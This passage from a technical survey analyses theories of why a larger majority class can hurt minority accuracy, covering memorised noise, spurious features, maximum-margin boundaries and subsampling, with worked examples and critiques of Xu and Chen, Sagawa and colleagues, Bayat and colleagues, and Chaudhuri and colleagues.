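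Every example of class k, by contrast, adds the same feature vector u_k. These contributions don't cancel, so the response to the feature grows in proportion to |S_k| rather than its square root. Comparing this response with the response of class j's neurons gives the signal-to-noise ratio.

In this account, extra majority examples make the majority's neurons respond more strongly to every kind of noise, including the noise in minority examples, but do not damage what the network has learned about the minority.

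### A minority of 100 examples

The numbers in this illustration are all invented. One of two classes has 100 training examples, and the squared noise-overlap ratio is 5, as in the example of cats and dogs. L and all the constants equal 1. In the feature bound, ‖u_k‖⁴/‖A_kᵀA_j‖² is 0.05, which makes the two bounds equal when both classes have 100 examples.

| Minority examples | Majority examples | Bound from memorised noise, atypical minority examples | Bound from the feature, all minority examples |
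|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | exp(−5) = 0.7% | exp(−5) = 0.7% |
| 100 | 500 | exp(−1) = 37% | exp(−1) = 37% |
| 100 | 1,000 | exp(−0.5) = 61%, but condition fails | exp(−0.5) = 61%, but condition fails |
| 500 | 500 | exp(−5) = 0.7% | exp(−25), almost zero |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | exp(−5) = 0.7% | exp(−50), almost zero |

When only the majority grows, both bounds rise. The theorem's guarantees end at 500 majority examples, where both ratios equal 1. Beyond that size, the formula still gives a number, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the error stays below it. If C₂ were 2 instead of 1, the noise guarantee would end at 250.

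When both classes grow together, the noise bound, which covers examples that the network can classify only by their noise, stays the same because more data strengthens the responses of both classes' neurons equally. The feature bound, which covers examples with a clear feature, improves rapidly because the response to the feature grows faster than the response to noise.

The harm should also depend on which majority class grows. If the squared overlap ratio were 50 instead of 5, the noise guarantee would hold until the majority reached 5,000 examples. So if dogs vary in more cat-like ways than lorries do, extra dogs should interfere more with cats than extra lorries would.

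Subsampling the majority from 1,000 examples to 100 restores the minority's bounds to 0.7% but weakens the guarantee for the majority. If the two classes mirror each other, the majority's noise bound rises from exp(−50) to exp(−5).

The same estimates suggest a correction that keeps all the training data, although Xu and Chen do not propose it. Dividing each class's score by the square root of its number of training examples would remove |S_j| from both of the minority's bounds. The minority would get the same 0.7% as with subsampling, and the majority's feature bound would still benefit from all 1,000 examples. So even if the theorem describes real networks correctly, it does not show that subsampling is the best remedy.

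### From a rising bound to a rising error

Xu and Chen infer from the noise bound that "increasing majority hurts minority". They offer this as an explanation of why subsampling worked for Sagawa and colleagues. Those experiments involved groups and a spurious feature that this model lacks.

The upper bound alone does not prove that a larger majority raises the error. In the example, the bound rises from 0.7% to 37%, but an error of 0.5% at both majority sizes would satisfy it. A proof of harm also needs a lower bound showing that the error must be high when the majority is large.

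The third part of the theorem appears to show that a sufficiently large majority can raise the minority's error. Suppose the minority starts with a strong enough feature that its error is close to zero. As the majority grows, the signal-to-noise ratio and the noise correlation ratio both fall. Once both are below C₃, the minority's error must be at least c₃, so the error has risen if c₃ is higher than the error at the start. This would not show that each additional majority example does harm, and the theorem does not describe what happens between the two regimes.

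The printed proof of the third part does not quite establish this. Earlier in the proof, the noise stored by class j's neurons grows with the square root of class j's size, but the proof of the lower bound uses the minority's size instead. The resulting condition does not include the relative sizes of the classes, so the proof can't show what happens when only the majority grows. This looks like a repairable slip, since restoring class j's size gives the condition stated in the theorem, and the remaining steps seem to work.

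Even then, the two bounds cannot be combined to show that error on atypical examples rises, because the lower bound covers all of the minority's examples and the noise bound covers only the atypical ones. An argument that a larger majority does harm would depend on the feature bound, which Xu and Chen do not use in theirs.

#### The unspecified constants

The constants also limit what we can predict from the theorem. If c₂ were 0.1 instead of 1, the noise bounds in the example would be 61%, 90% and 95%. They would still rise as the majority grew, but they would be too loose to constrain the error much at any majority size. A practitioner therefore can't use the theorem to judge whether a ratio of 10 to 1 is dangerous.

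#### The balanced-gradient lemma

The square-root rule assumes that the network stores about as much noise from each minority example as from each majority example. How much it stores depends on its error on the example during training, measured as one minus the probability it gives the correct label. Xu and Chen prove that this error differs by at most a constant factor, κ, between any two training examples. The idea builds on Kou and colleagues, who showed that the losses of all training examples fall at about the same rate when the two classes are equally likely.

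A constant factor can matter a lot here, because a majority ten times as large as the minority has an advantage in stored noise of only a factor of √10, or about 3.2. That advantage would almost disappear if the network stored a third as much noise from each majority example as from each minority one.

This could happen if the network fits majority examples sooner. Every example in a class strengthens the same feature, so a large class learns its feature faster. The lemma's printed proof counts the feature's contribution from one example at a time, but the gradient adds it up over the whole class. The difference is harmless if the noise patches are so long that the network fits each example mainly through its own noise. Kou and colleagues explicitly assume patches this long. Xu and Chen do not assume this directly, and their other conditions do not seem to guarantee it when the feature is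 strong.

The lemma can also fail for real networks when classes are very uneven. Bachoc and colleagues found a long delay in learning a class of 50 images. During that delay, the network's errors on that class must have been much larger than its errors on the others, so it may have stored more noise from each minority image. This would reduce the effect the theorem describes.

#### The conditions on the amount of data

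The theorem also requires the network and inputs to be large compared with the total number of training examples, n. One condition implies that the network needs at least 10Cn neurons per class, where C is an unspecified large constant. Even if C were 1, two classes of 100 examples each would require 2,000 neurons per class. Increasing one class to 1,000 examples would raise the requirement to 11,000 neurons per class.

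A second condition, on the noise, is harder to meet. If the noise were equally strong in every direction, C were 1 and the allowed chance of failure were 5%, each input would need about 7 million numbers for 200 training examples and about 350 million for 1,100, compared with the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture.

If the network and inputs are large enough to meet these requirements for the largest majority, they also meet them for smaller ones, so we can still use the theorem to compare majorities of different sizes. But it doesn't apply to a fixed network as the majority grows without limit, because n eventually becomes too large for the requirements to hold.

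The theorem also requires that the overlap of a class's noise with itself be at most C times its overlap with any other class's noise. It therefore does not cover classes whose noise does not overlap, where memorisation should help most and extra majority examples should do the least harm.

#### A moving set of atypical examples

A further problem is that the definition of atypical examples depends on the trained network. Adding majority examples changes the network, so it may also change which minority examples count as atypical. The bounds for 100 and 500 majority examples may therefore concern different sets of pictures. If they do, a higher error on the second set would not show that the network had become worse at classifying any particular picture.

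The definition also selects examples that the class's own neurons respond to strongly, which makes them easier to classify than their name suggests. A minority example that is unusual in a way not seen in training may produce only a weak response. The noise bound does not apply to such an example, even though a network is most likely to misclassify examples of this kind.

Despite these gaps, the proof supports the mechanism better than the bound alone does. It estimates the neurons' responses from both above and below, up to constant factors. If the balanced-gradient lemma holds with a κ that does not depend on the class ratio, majority noise must produce a stronger response than the minority's own noise once the majority is large enough. It is less certain that this happens at the class ratios, feature strengths and network sizes found in practice.

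### Experiments with equal classes

Xu and Chen tested the theorem on synthetic data with five classes and 1,000 dimensions. They set the noise correlation ratio by adjusting the strength of one direction in each class's noise. The network had 100 neurons per class, and they trained it for 20 passes.

The experiments used 100 training examples in each class, with feature lengths from 0.001 to 3.8 and noise correlation ratios from 1 to 1,400. Accuracy on new examples increased with both. At high ratios it was nearly perfect even when the feature's length was close to zero, so the network must have recognised the classes by their noise. This is good evidence that memorised noise can help.

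They then varied the number of examples per class from 10 to 200. More data improved accuracy when the network had to rely on the feature, but accuracy stayed roughly constant when the feature was negligible and the network had to rely on the noise. Both results match what the theorem predicts when all classes grow together.

Every class had the same number of examples in all these runs, so they did not test whether a larger majority hurts the minority. With 500 training examples in total, the theorem requires at least 5,000 neurons per class, but the network had 100 per class. The results therefore suggest that memorised noise can be useful under weaker conditions than the proof requires.

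A simple extension of the experiment would keep one class at 100 examples, increase the others from 100 to 1,000, and measure accuracy on a fixed set of new examples from the first class. Comparing majority classes with similar and dissimilar noise would help separate the effect of memorised noise from that of a shifted threshold. If the theorem's mechanism is responsible, a majority with similar noise should do more harm than an equally large one with dissimilar noise.

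For real images, Xu and Chen used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. They first measured the overlaps between the digits' covariances, and report that the noise correlation ratios are large enough for memorisation to help. They then scored each training image by how much it adds to the squared size of its class's covariance:

score(x) = ‖covariance of the class‖² − ‖covariance of the class without x‖²

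This score requires no trained network. Images with high scores were mostly scrawled digits and objects that are hard to classify. Removing high-scoring images and retraining lowered accuracy much more than removing the same share of low-scoring ones. The experiments used LeNet, a small image network, and the larger ResNet-18.

The result supports the view that atypical training images are valuable, which Feldman and Zhang had already found by a different method. It is weaker evidence for the theorem's explanation of why they are valuable. Images with high scores differ most from the rest of their class, so removing them would also hurt a network that learned a separate visible feature for each rare subtype. The experiments also did not compare different majority sizes. The score could help with such a comparison, because it could identify atypical test images without using a trained network.

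### Extensions to private training

Two papers from 2026 apply similar models to differentially private training, which limits how much a network can reveal about any one training example. The standard method, DP-SGD, caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update. This makes individual examples harder to memorise, so it indirectly tests whether memorisation is useful.

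Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, adopted the class-dependent noise of Xu and Chen. In simplified form, each exponent in their bound for atypical examples is minus a constant times

[(L √|S_k| Λ_k ‖A_kᵀA_k‖ − P) / (√|S_j| ‖A_kᵀA_j‖ + Q)]²

where Λ_k reflects the cap on gradients, and P and Q increase with the privacy noise. With no cap and no privacy noise, this becomes the earlier bound. A larger majority still raises it, but less so when Q is large, because the privacy noise then interferes more than the majority's memorised noise does.

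They used a separate network, trained without privacy, to fix the set of atypical examples, so they compared private and ordinary training on the same examples. A study of majority size could fix its atypical examples in the same way.

The paper's experiments support the claim that memorisation helps accuracy. In the synthetic data, private training greatly reduced how much noise the network memorised, and accuracy fell sharply when the feature was weak, even at high noise correlation ratios. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ordinary networks were about equally accurate on typical and atypical test images, while private networks did noticeably worse on the atypical ones. But the synthetic classes again had 100 training examples each, so the synthetic runs do not test the effect of a larger majority.

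*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) does include unequal groups. Each class in this second model has a common feature and a rare one, but the noise has the same shape in every class, so the noise correlation ratio plays no role. The paper's upper bound on a group's loss contains a term proportional to 1/(γ√n), where γ is the group's share of the n training examples. If a group stays at 100 examples while the total grows from 200 to 1,100, this term becomes about 2.3 times as large.

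They also prove a lower bound on the expected loss, with a positive term that grows as the group's share falls. This comes closer to proving harm, but only if the privacy noise stays constant as the dataset grows. Under the formula Zhang and colleagues use, the noise needed for a given privacy guarantee falls in proportion to 1/n. The positive term then shrinks as the majority grows, so the bound no longer implies harm.

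In Xu and Chen's synthetic experiment, the groups with longer features had lower loss, and the gaps between groups widened as the privacy noise increased. The largest group, with 44% of the data, also had the longest feature, and the smallest, with 11%, had the shortest, so the effects of group size and feature length are hard to separate. Xu and Chen report that a further experiment confirmed an effect of class size under private training. Because private training suppresses memorisation, such an effect would be weak evidence that memorised majority noise harms the minority in ordinary training.

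## When memorising the minority costs less than learning the right feature

In Xu and Chen's theorem, the noise a network memorises from a large class interferes with new minority examples. In the theory that accompanies Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 experiments, memorisation instead does harm by letting a model fit the minority groups without learning the feature that would classify new members of those groups correctly. The memorised noise itself has no effect on new examples.

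### Core, spurious and noise inputs

The theory uses a simpler version of their simulated data, in which the label y and the spurious attribute a again agree only in the majority groups. An input has three parts:

- one core number, normally distributed with mean y and variance σ²_core
- one spurious number, normally distributed with mean a and variance σ²_spu
- N noise numbers, each with mean 0 and variance σ²_noise/N

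The noise numbers carry no information about the label or the attribute. When N is very large, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost at right angles, and each has a length of about σ_noise. A linear model can therefore memorise any training example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to its weights, which changes the example's score but has almost no effect on the scores of other examples.

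### Why weights on the loss stop mattering

A linear model with weights w predicts the sign of w·x. The margin of training example i is mᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ), which is positive if the model classifies the example correctly. Once the margin is large, the logistic loss on the example is close to e^(−mᵢ). Multiplying this loss by a weight β gives

β · e^(−mᵢ) = e^(−(mᵢ − log β))

Counting an example β times is therefore like subtracting log β from its margin. In CelebA, a blond man counts 52 times as much as a non-blond woman, so the amount subtracted is about 4.

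If some w classifies every training example correctly, doubling w doubles every margin and lowers the loss. Without a penalty on the size of w, training keeps lengthening it, and the margins grow without limit. A handicap of 4 matters a great deal when margins are around 4 but hardly at all when they are around 400. In the limit, only the smallest margins affect the direction of w. However the examples are weighted in the loss, the model approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which is the shortest w that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

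Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, illustrate this with 100 points in a plane. They cut the weight of half the examples in one class to a tenth. Reweighting changed the path of gradient descent, but training still ended at the same maximum-margin boundary.

Convergence to the maximum-margin classifier is slow, because the length of w grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Reweighting can therefore work well if training stops early, or if a strong penalty keeps the weights short, as in the benchmark comparisons. Subsampling does not depend on either condition, because removing examples that the classifier has to fit can change the maximum-margin classifier itself.

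### The price of each feature

Training ends at the shortest w that fits all the data, so the model will rely more on whichever feature allows a shorter w. Sagawa and colleagues compare the two options in a pair of propositions.

Proposition 1 is about using the spurious feature. That feature classifies the majority examples correctly, so the model only has to memorise the n_min minority examples. Some classifier of this kind fits all the training data with

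‖w‖² ≤ γ₁ + γ₂ · n_min / σ²_noise

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Dividing by σ²_noise reflects the fact that weaker noise requires larger weights to memorise an example.

Proposition 2 covers classifiers that ignore the spurious feature. The core feature is noisy, so it points to the wrong label for some examples in every group. If σ_core is 1, this happens for 16% of them. The model has to memorise all of these, and most are in the majority groups because most examples are. Any such classifier that fits n training examples has

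‖w‖² ≥ γ₃ · n / σ²_noise

for another constant γ₃. The price of the spurious feature therefore depends on the number of minority examples, while the price of the core feature depends on the total.

Suppose there are 100 minority examples and every example is equally hard to memorise. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise those 100 examples, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise 16% of all examples. That 16% exceeds 100 once the total passes about 630, so with more than about 530 majority examples, using the spurious feature requires less memorisation. Adding majority examples increases the memorisation needed to use the core feature, which the minority examples depend on, even though the minority examples are as informative as before.

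The costs are not really equal, because memorising an example only has to make up the amount by which its margin falls short of 1. When N is very large, finding the maximum-margin classifier amounts to choosing the core and spurious weights that minimise

w_core² + w_spu² + (1/σ²_noise) · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w_core · x_core,i + w_spu · x_spu,i))²

This is the objective of a classifier with two inputs, trained with a standard squared hinge loss and no group weights. The noise inputs account for the last term on the training data but contribute almost nothing on new data. A huge model trained with reweighting therefore classifies new examples as a two-input model trained without reweighting would.

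Solving this smaller problem numerically shows how minority error changes as the majority grows. The last column assumes that σ_core is 1, the spurious feature has almost no noise, and the sample is large with the ratio shown.

| Majority examples | Minority examples | To memorise with the spurious feature | To memorise with the core feature | Error on new minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
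| 100 | 100 | 100 | 32 | 16% |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 63 | 33% |
| 530 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 45% |
| 900 | 100 | 100 | 159 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,602 | over 99% |

The error rises gradually because the best solution mixes the two features. The number of minority examples is fixed, so in this model, adding majority examples does increase the error on the minority. A two-input classifier trained with the groups reweighted to equal importance would stay at 16% error in every row.

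The 58% at nine to one is close to the largest simulated models' 55% and to the 54% for the rule that minimises average error. In this theory, the figures are similar because memorisation only cancels the reweighting, which leaves roughly the harm that ordinary training would have done in a small model. This fits Chaudhuri and colleagues' result with their four-input classifier.

### How subsampling reverses the choice

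Subsampling the 900 majority examples to 100 leaves a training set of 200. A model that uses the spurious feature must then memorise 100 examples, while one that uses the core feature must memorise 32, so the core feature again requires less memorisation. This holds for any number of minority examples, because after subsampling the spurious feature always leaves half the data to memorise and the core feature leaves 16%.

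The benefit comes from changing the ratio, so we can also get it without discarding data, by requiring a larger margin from minority examples than from majority ones. Memorising a minority example then needs a larger weight, which makes relying on the spurious feature less favourable. The ratio between the two required margins has to stay fixed as w grows. A constant added to the margin, such as the log(R) used in logit adjustment, matters less and less as training continues, for the same reason that a weight on the loss does.

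### Theorem 1 and its condition

Sagawa and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier fails, but their proof covers only extreme imbalance. Theorem 1 requires at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, and at least 100 minority examples, so the smallest training set it covers has 200,100 examples. The core feature must have a variance of at least 1, and the spurious feature must be almost free of noise. The noise inputs must not be too strong, because the model could then memorise examples with very small weights, without relying much on either feature. Under these conditions, and with enough noise inputs, the worst-group error is very likely to be at least two thirds. With no noise inputs and unlimited data, a reweighted classifier at the same 2,000 to 1 ratio has a worst-group error below one quarter.

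For comparison, Waterbirds has 19 majority examples for each minority one, and the simulations had nine. The figure of 2,000 probably comes from loose constants in the proof, since the minority error in the calculation above doubles at a ratio of only three to one.

The theorem compares large and small models at a given imbalance, so it doesn't establish what happens when majority examples are added. The propositions are more relevant to that question, but they only bound the weight norm needed to use each feature. The theory also assumes a linear model whose noise inputs make every example equally easy to memorise. In a real network, some examples may be much easier to memorise than others.

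### Does Xu and Chen's theorem explain the same experiments?

Xu and Chen claim to explain why subsampling worked, and the simulations by Sagawa and colleagues are a good test of that claim. The simulations contain equal numbers of examples with y = +1 and y = −1 at every majority share, so only the balance between groups changes. The noise correlation ratio depends on class sizes, so increasing the majority groups' share does not change it. The theorem therefore predicts no harm, but worst-group error rose in the simulations.

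The image results do not fit well either. If noise memorised from 138,503 non-blond photographs were the main problem on CelebA, it should affect blond women as well as blond men, since nothing in the theorem singles out the men. Balancing the classes should also work about as well as balancing the groups, but Idrissi and colleagues found that class subsampling was about six points worse than group subsampling on both CelebA and Waterbirds.

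So the claim does not explain these experiments. Both theories use the word "memorisation", but the first concerns groups within classes, with a misleading feature and noise that never helps with new examples, whereas the second concerns whole classes, with no misleading feature and noise that does help with new examples. The second mechanism could still add to the harm when the smallest group belongs to the smaller class, as blond men and waterbirds on land do.

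Treating the background as part of the noise might unify the theories. A waterbird on land would then have noise resembling that of the landbirds, and landbird neurons would respond strongly to it. But Xu and Chen give each class a single noise distribution, centred on zero, and their bounds do not cover a subgroup whose noise consistently resembles another class's.

### Spurious features with and without memorisation

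Bayat and colleagues argue that a spurious feature alone does not always lead to poor accuracy, and that the damage comes from combining it with memorisation. They adapt the same three-part input. In their running example of telling cows from camels, the animal is the core feature, grass or sand is the spurious feature, and irrelevant pixels are the noise. The spurious feature matches the label in 90% of training examples, and they make it five times as strong so that gradient descent learns it sooner.

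Without noise inputs, the model first learned the background and classified the majority correctly. It then corrected its errors on the minority, which it could do only by using the core feature, and eventually classified new examples of both kinds perfectly, so the only harm was a delay. With noise inputs, the model again learned the background first, but then memorised the minority examples. Its training loss fell to zero, so there was no error left to make it learn the core feature, and it failed on new minority examples. The results were similar with two spurious features, where accuracy on the smallest group was no better than guessing.

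A theorem shows that, as the training set grows, the model without noise inputs relies only on the core feature, while the model with noise inputs predicts the spurious attribute on every new example. This holds under certain conditions on the penalty and the strength of the features. The majority share only has to exceed 50.1%, a far smaller imbalance than 2,000 to 1.

One condition, as printed, seems too weak. It requires only that the number of noise inputs be much larger than the logarithm of the number of training examples. A linear model with far fewer weights than training examples cannot memorise a tenth of them, so the second result must need many more noise inputs than this condition requires.

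The theorems differ so much because they assume different flaws in the core feature. In Sagawa and colleagues' theorem the feature is unreliable, so a model that uses it must also memorise the examples it gets wrong, and a larger majority means more of them. In Bayat and colleagues' theorem the feature is in effect perfect but weak, so the model learns it slowly and may fit the training data before it has learned it. Their conclusion that lasting harm requires memorisation depends on the feature being in effect perfect. If the feature is wrong for 16% of examples and the majority outnumbers the minority nine to one, a two-input model that can't memorise anything still misclassifies more than half of new minority examples after ordinary training.

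One test for memorisation in real networks estimated how much the prediction for each Waterbirds training picture depends on having that picture in the training set. Under ordinary training, the dependence was greater for the minority groups. The theory predicts this, but it is not strong evidence that memorisation caused the errors. Pictures from a small group have few others like them, so removing one would matter more even if memorising it were useful.

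#### A correction for each example

Their remedy, memorisation-aware training, keeps all the data. It first trains two networks on separate halves of the training set, encouraging both to use shortcuts. Each example then gets a prediction from the network that wasn't trained on it, and these predictions shift the main network's scores during training. Suppose that 90% of the pictures the first networks classify as "landbird" show landbirds and 10% show waterbirds. For these pictures, the main network must score "waterbird" above "landbird" by an extra log(9), or about 2.2, to be as confident in "waterbird" as it would be without the shift. Unlike logit adjustment by class frequency, this method can correct in opposite directions on land and water backgrounds.

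| Worst-group accuracy in % | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| Group DRO | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| Memorisation-aware training | 88.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 74.0 |

All three methods used group labels to choose settings and stopping points, but only group DRO used them in training. With no group labels at all, memorisation-aware training still scored 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.9% on CelebA. On CivilComments, its advantage over ordinary training shrank to less than one percentage point.

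Idrissi and colleagues got much higher scores from ordinary training on the two image datasets by tuning more, so the gains there may be overstated. Bayat and colleagues did not test subsampling, but their method scored one point lower than Idrissi and colleagues' group subsampling on Waterbirds, five points higher on CelebA and nearly six higher on MultiNLI. Differences in tuning make this comparison rough, but it suggests that a method can use all the majority data and still protect the worst group about as well as subsampling does.

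It is less clear that the method works by the mechanism in the theory. In the illustration with 100 points, shifting the scores changed the final decision boundary, whereas reweighting did not. But that shift grew in proportion to the length of the weight vector w, while the shift in the actual method stays fixed. The effect of a fixed shift should fade in a very long run without a penalty on the weights, although the benchmark runs used weight decay and stopped early.

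Bayat and colleagues do not regard all memorisation as harmful. In a small regression task with errors in the training targets, they varied only the strength of the noise inputs. At a low strength, the model learned the true curve and used the noise inputs to memorise the errors, which did not hurt its predictions on new data. At ten times that strength, it relied on the noise inputs instead of learning much of the curve. With no noise inputs, it distorted the curve to fit every wrong target and did badly on new data. Giving a model a separate way to memorise errors can therefore protect what it has learned, provided memorising isn't so easy that it replaces learning.

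### A model in which size does no harm

Sagawa and colleagues' theory suggests that larger models perform worse on minority groups. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its 2022 preprint said that overparameterisation "always improves" minority performance. The 2025 published version claims only that overparameterisation improves minority performance or does not harm it, in the limit of large samples and for inputs spread evenly over a sphere.

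The model predicts a number instead of a class. Inputs have the same distribution in both groups, but the correct output is β₀·x for the minority and β₁·x for the majority, plus random noise. The model passes each input through N fixed random neurons and fits only the last layer, by least squares. If several solutions fit the data exactly, it uses the one whose weights have the smallest norm. As N grows beyond the number of training examples, the error on the minority falls or levels off, for any majority share and any angle between β₀ and β₁.

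A larger majority still raises the minority's error in this model. With unlimited data, the best single linear fit is an average of β₀ and β₁, weighted by the groups' shares. If the majority's share is π, the minority's squared error is π² · ‖β₁ − β₀‖². In the worst case, the two relations are exact opposites. If the error is scaled so that always predicting zero gives 1, the minority's error is 1 with equal groups and 2.56 when the majority makes up 80% of the data.

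This result and the earlier one rest on different assumptions. Here, the correct output for the same input differs between the two groups, and nothing in the input reveals the group, so no single model can be right for both. The setup has no core feature that works everywhere and no shortcut that a larger model would tend to use. The result also describes what happens as a model grows beyond the size needed to fit all the data, whereas Sagawa and colleagues compared models that could fit all the data with smaller ones that could not.

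The training procedure may matter more than either of these. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* studies ordinary training, whereas in the 2020 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, increasing model size did harm mainly under reweighting. With ordinary training on CelebA, they found high worst-group error at every model size, so the two papers hardly conflict on this point.

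The favourable result has exceptions even in its own setting. The preprint reports that in a plain linear model with little random error, increasing the model's size hurt the minority. That model was set aside partly because this did not match experiments with deep networks. In a classification version with random neurons, larger models helped the minority when the angle between β₀ and β₁ was acute and harmed it when obtuse.

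In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that both groups have the same inputs. They also study least-squares regression with a fixed random layer, but some of their input features vary only in the minority group. Under some conditions, the minority's error levelled off above the majority's however large the model became. The gap was wider when the groups shared fewer of the features. The extra features are not shortcuts, because they are constant in the majority data and cannot predict anything there. A difference in inputs can therefore leave a gap that larger models do not close, even without a misleading feature.

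## How extreme majority points move the boundary

A larger majority class can also lower minority accuracy when there is no misleading feature and no memorised noise. In the toy example of two Gaussian classes on a line, the larger majority sample included points farther from its mean, which pushed the maximum-margin boundary towards the minority. Chaudhuri and colleagues use extreme value theory to prove theorems about this effect.

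### How far a sample reaches

The tail function U(n) of a distribution is the value that a draw exceeds with probability 1/n. On average, one of n draws exceeds U(n), so U(n) is a good estimate of the largest draw. For a standard normal distribution, U(100) is 2.33 and U(10,000) is 3.72.

Extreme-value theory describes how the largest of n draws, M_n, behaves as n grows. Its central result is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem: if the rescaled maximum (M_n − b_n)/a_n converges to a limiting distribution for some choice of centre b_n and scale a_n, the limit has one of three shapes.

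Distributions of the Weibull type, such as the uniform, have a finite endpoint, and U(n) approaches it as n grows. The Gumbel type includes the normal and exponential distributions. For the normal, U(n) grows without limit but very slowly, roughly as √(2 log n). The Fréchet type covers distributions such as the Pareto, whose tails shrink only as a power of distance.

Chaudhuri and colleagues analyse the first two types. Their abstract uses the term "heavy tails", which statisticians normally reserve for the Fréchet type, but the theorems are about tails like those of the normal distribution. Heavier tails would probably make the effect larger. For example, if the chance of exceeding x were 1/x⁴, U would rise from 3.2 at 100 draws to 10 at 10,000.

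### Two classes on a line

Suppose the majority has p examples centred at −μ, the minority has m examples centred at μ, and both classes have the same symmetric shape. The rightmost majority point lies at about −μ + U(p), and the leftmost minority point at about μ − U(m). The maximum-margin boundary is halfway between them:

boundary ≈ (U(p) − U(m)) / 2

The boundary's offset from the midpoint does not depend on the distance between the classes. With 100 minority and 10,000 majority examples from normal distributions, the boundary lies 0.70 on the minority's side of the midpoint. After subsampling, on average the extreme points of both classes extend equally far and the boundary is near the midpoint, although in a single run it is typically about 0.3 to one side.

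The table covers two normal classes with variance 1 and centres at −μ and μ, where μ = 4. The minority stays at 100 examples while the majority grows. The third column gives log(R)/(2μ), the threshold that would minimise average error if new data had the same class ratio R.

| Majority examples | Maximum-margin boundary | Threshold with lowest average error | Error on new minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|
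| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.015% |
| 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.12% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 0.27% |

The minority sample never changes here, so the added majority examples clearly cause the rise in minority error. But even with a million majority examples, that error reaches only about 1 in 400, and each tenfold increase in majority examples moves the boundary less than the one before.

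The second and third columns are also close, which means that in this example the extreme points push the boundary roughly to where a classifier that minimises average error would put it. The match depends on the distance between the classes. If the centres were at −8 and 8, the threshold with the lowest average error would be half as far from zero, while the maximum-margin boundary would stay where it is. In either case, moving the threshold by hand would again repair the damage. The harm is also specific to maximum-margin classifiers, and Chaudhuri and colleagues limit their claim to these in the abstract of the published version.

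### The theorems for classes

For distributions of the Gumbel type, Chaudhuri and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ and for large enough samples,

boundary from all the data ≥ ½ (U(p) − U(m)) (1 − λ)

distance of the subsampled boundary from zero ≤ ½ (U(p) − U(m)) λ

Here λ is log(3/δ) times the larger of the scales a_m and a_p, divided by U(p) − U(m). It measures the random scatter of the extreme points relative to the difference in reach. When λ is small, ordinary training puts the boundary much farther from the midpoint than subsampling does. But with 100 and 10,000 normally distributed examples and 90% confidence, λ is about 1, so the theorem guarantees almost no shift even though the typical shift is 0.70.

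Theorem 3 gives even looser bounds on the errors for normal distributions. If the minority is a fraction β of the majority's size, the worst-class error is at most 2ε/(γp) with subsampling and at least εγ^(1/4)/(2pβ^(1/12)) without it, where ε and γ are constants that set the confidence. These bounds show that subsampling gives a lower error only if the second exceeds the first. With γ at 0.1, which limits the confidence to less than 70%, that requires a majority about 10²² times as large as the minority. The direct calculation is therefore a better guide to datasets of ordinary size.

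Both theorems also require the classes to be separable, but normally distributed classes at a fixed distance eventually overlap as the majority grows. For the classes in the table, this would happen at around 100 million majority examples. Chaudhuri and colleagues avoid the overlap by moving the class centres apart as p grows, which makes the problem easier for larger majorities. The theorems therefore compare two ways of training at each majority size, but don't show what happens to a fixed pair of classes as the majority grows.

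For the Weibull type, Theorem 4 states that, with some constant probability, the boundary from all the data is at least as close to the midpoint as the subsampled one. For uniform classes that just touch, this probability is at least about 1/16, a bound too low to show that ordinary training is usually better. In this uniform case, if p is much larger than m and each class has width 1, the boundary's distance from the midpoint has the same distribution under both methods, with an average of 1/(2m), or 0.005 for 100 minority examples. The only difference is that the mistakes from ordinary training nearly always fall on the minority, while those from subsampling fall on either class by chance.

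Theorem 5 extends the comparison to several dimensions, where the boundary's direction can change as well as its position. To keep the direction nearly right, the theorem requires the majority's most extreme points to lie more than four times as far out as the minority's. For normally distributed classes, this distance grows as the square root of the logarithm of the class size, so the majority size p has to exceed roughly m¹⁶, where m is the minority size. With 100 minority examples, that is 10³² majority examples.

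### Groups and the tilt towards a spurious feature

In the version with groups, the classes are equal in size and the boundary tilts instead of shifting. The group with label y and attribute a is centred at yμ + aψ, where the vector μ points along the core feature and ψ along the spurious one. The two majority groups have p examples each, and the two minority groups have m each.

If the majority groups extend farther than the minority groups by more than 2‖ψ‖, the majority's extreme points lie nearest the boundary whatever its orientation. Training then produces the same classifier as it would without the minority examples. This classifier converges to weights on the core and spurious features in the ratio ‖μ‖ to ‖ψ‖, and subsampling gives a lower worst-group error (Theorem 6). If the difference in extent instead becomes negligible compared with ‖ψ‖, as it does for uniform groups, the classifier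 converges to using only the core feature (Theorem 7).

The tilt is slight in the example that Chaudhuri and colleagues give for normal groups. With 100 examples in each minority group and 10,000 in each majority group, the spurious weight is at most 0.12 times the core weight. If δ is 0.05, the minority groups' error at the distances they choose is about 1.6 in a billion, compared with 0.7 in a billion after subsampling.

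Theorem 6 also applies only to weak spurious features, because it requires 2‖ψ‖ to be less than the difference in reach, which is about 1.4 at these sizes. For a stronger feature, the same optimisation gives a spurious weight of roughly (U(p) − U(m))/(2‖ψ‖), which shrinks as the feature gets stronger. This weight then changes a minority example's score by half the difference in reach, or 0.70 again. By contrast, clearer spurious features did more harm to large models in Sagawa and colleagues' simulations.

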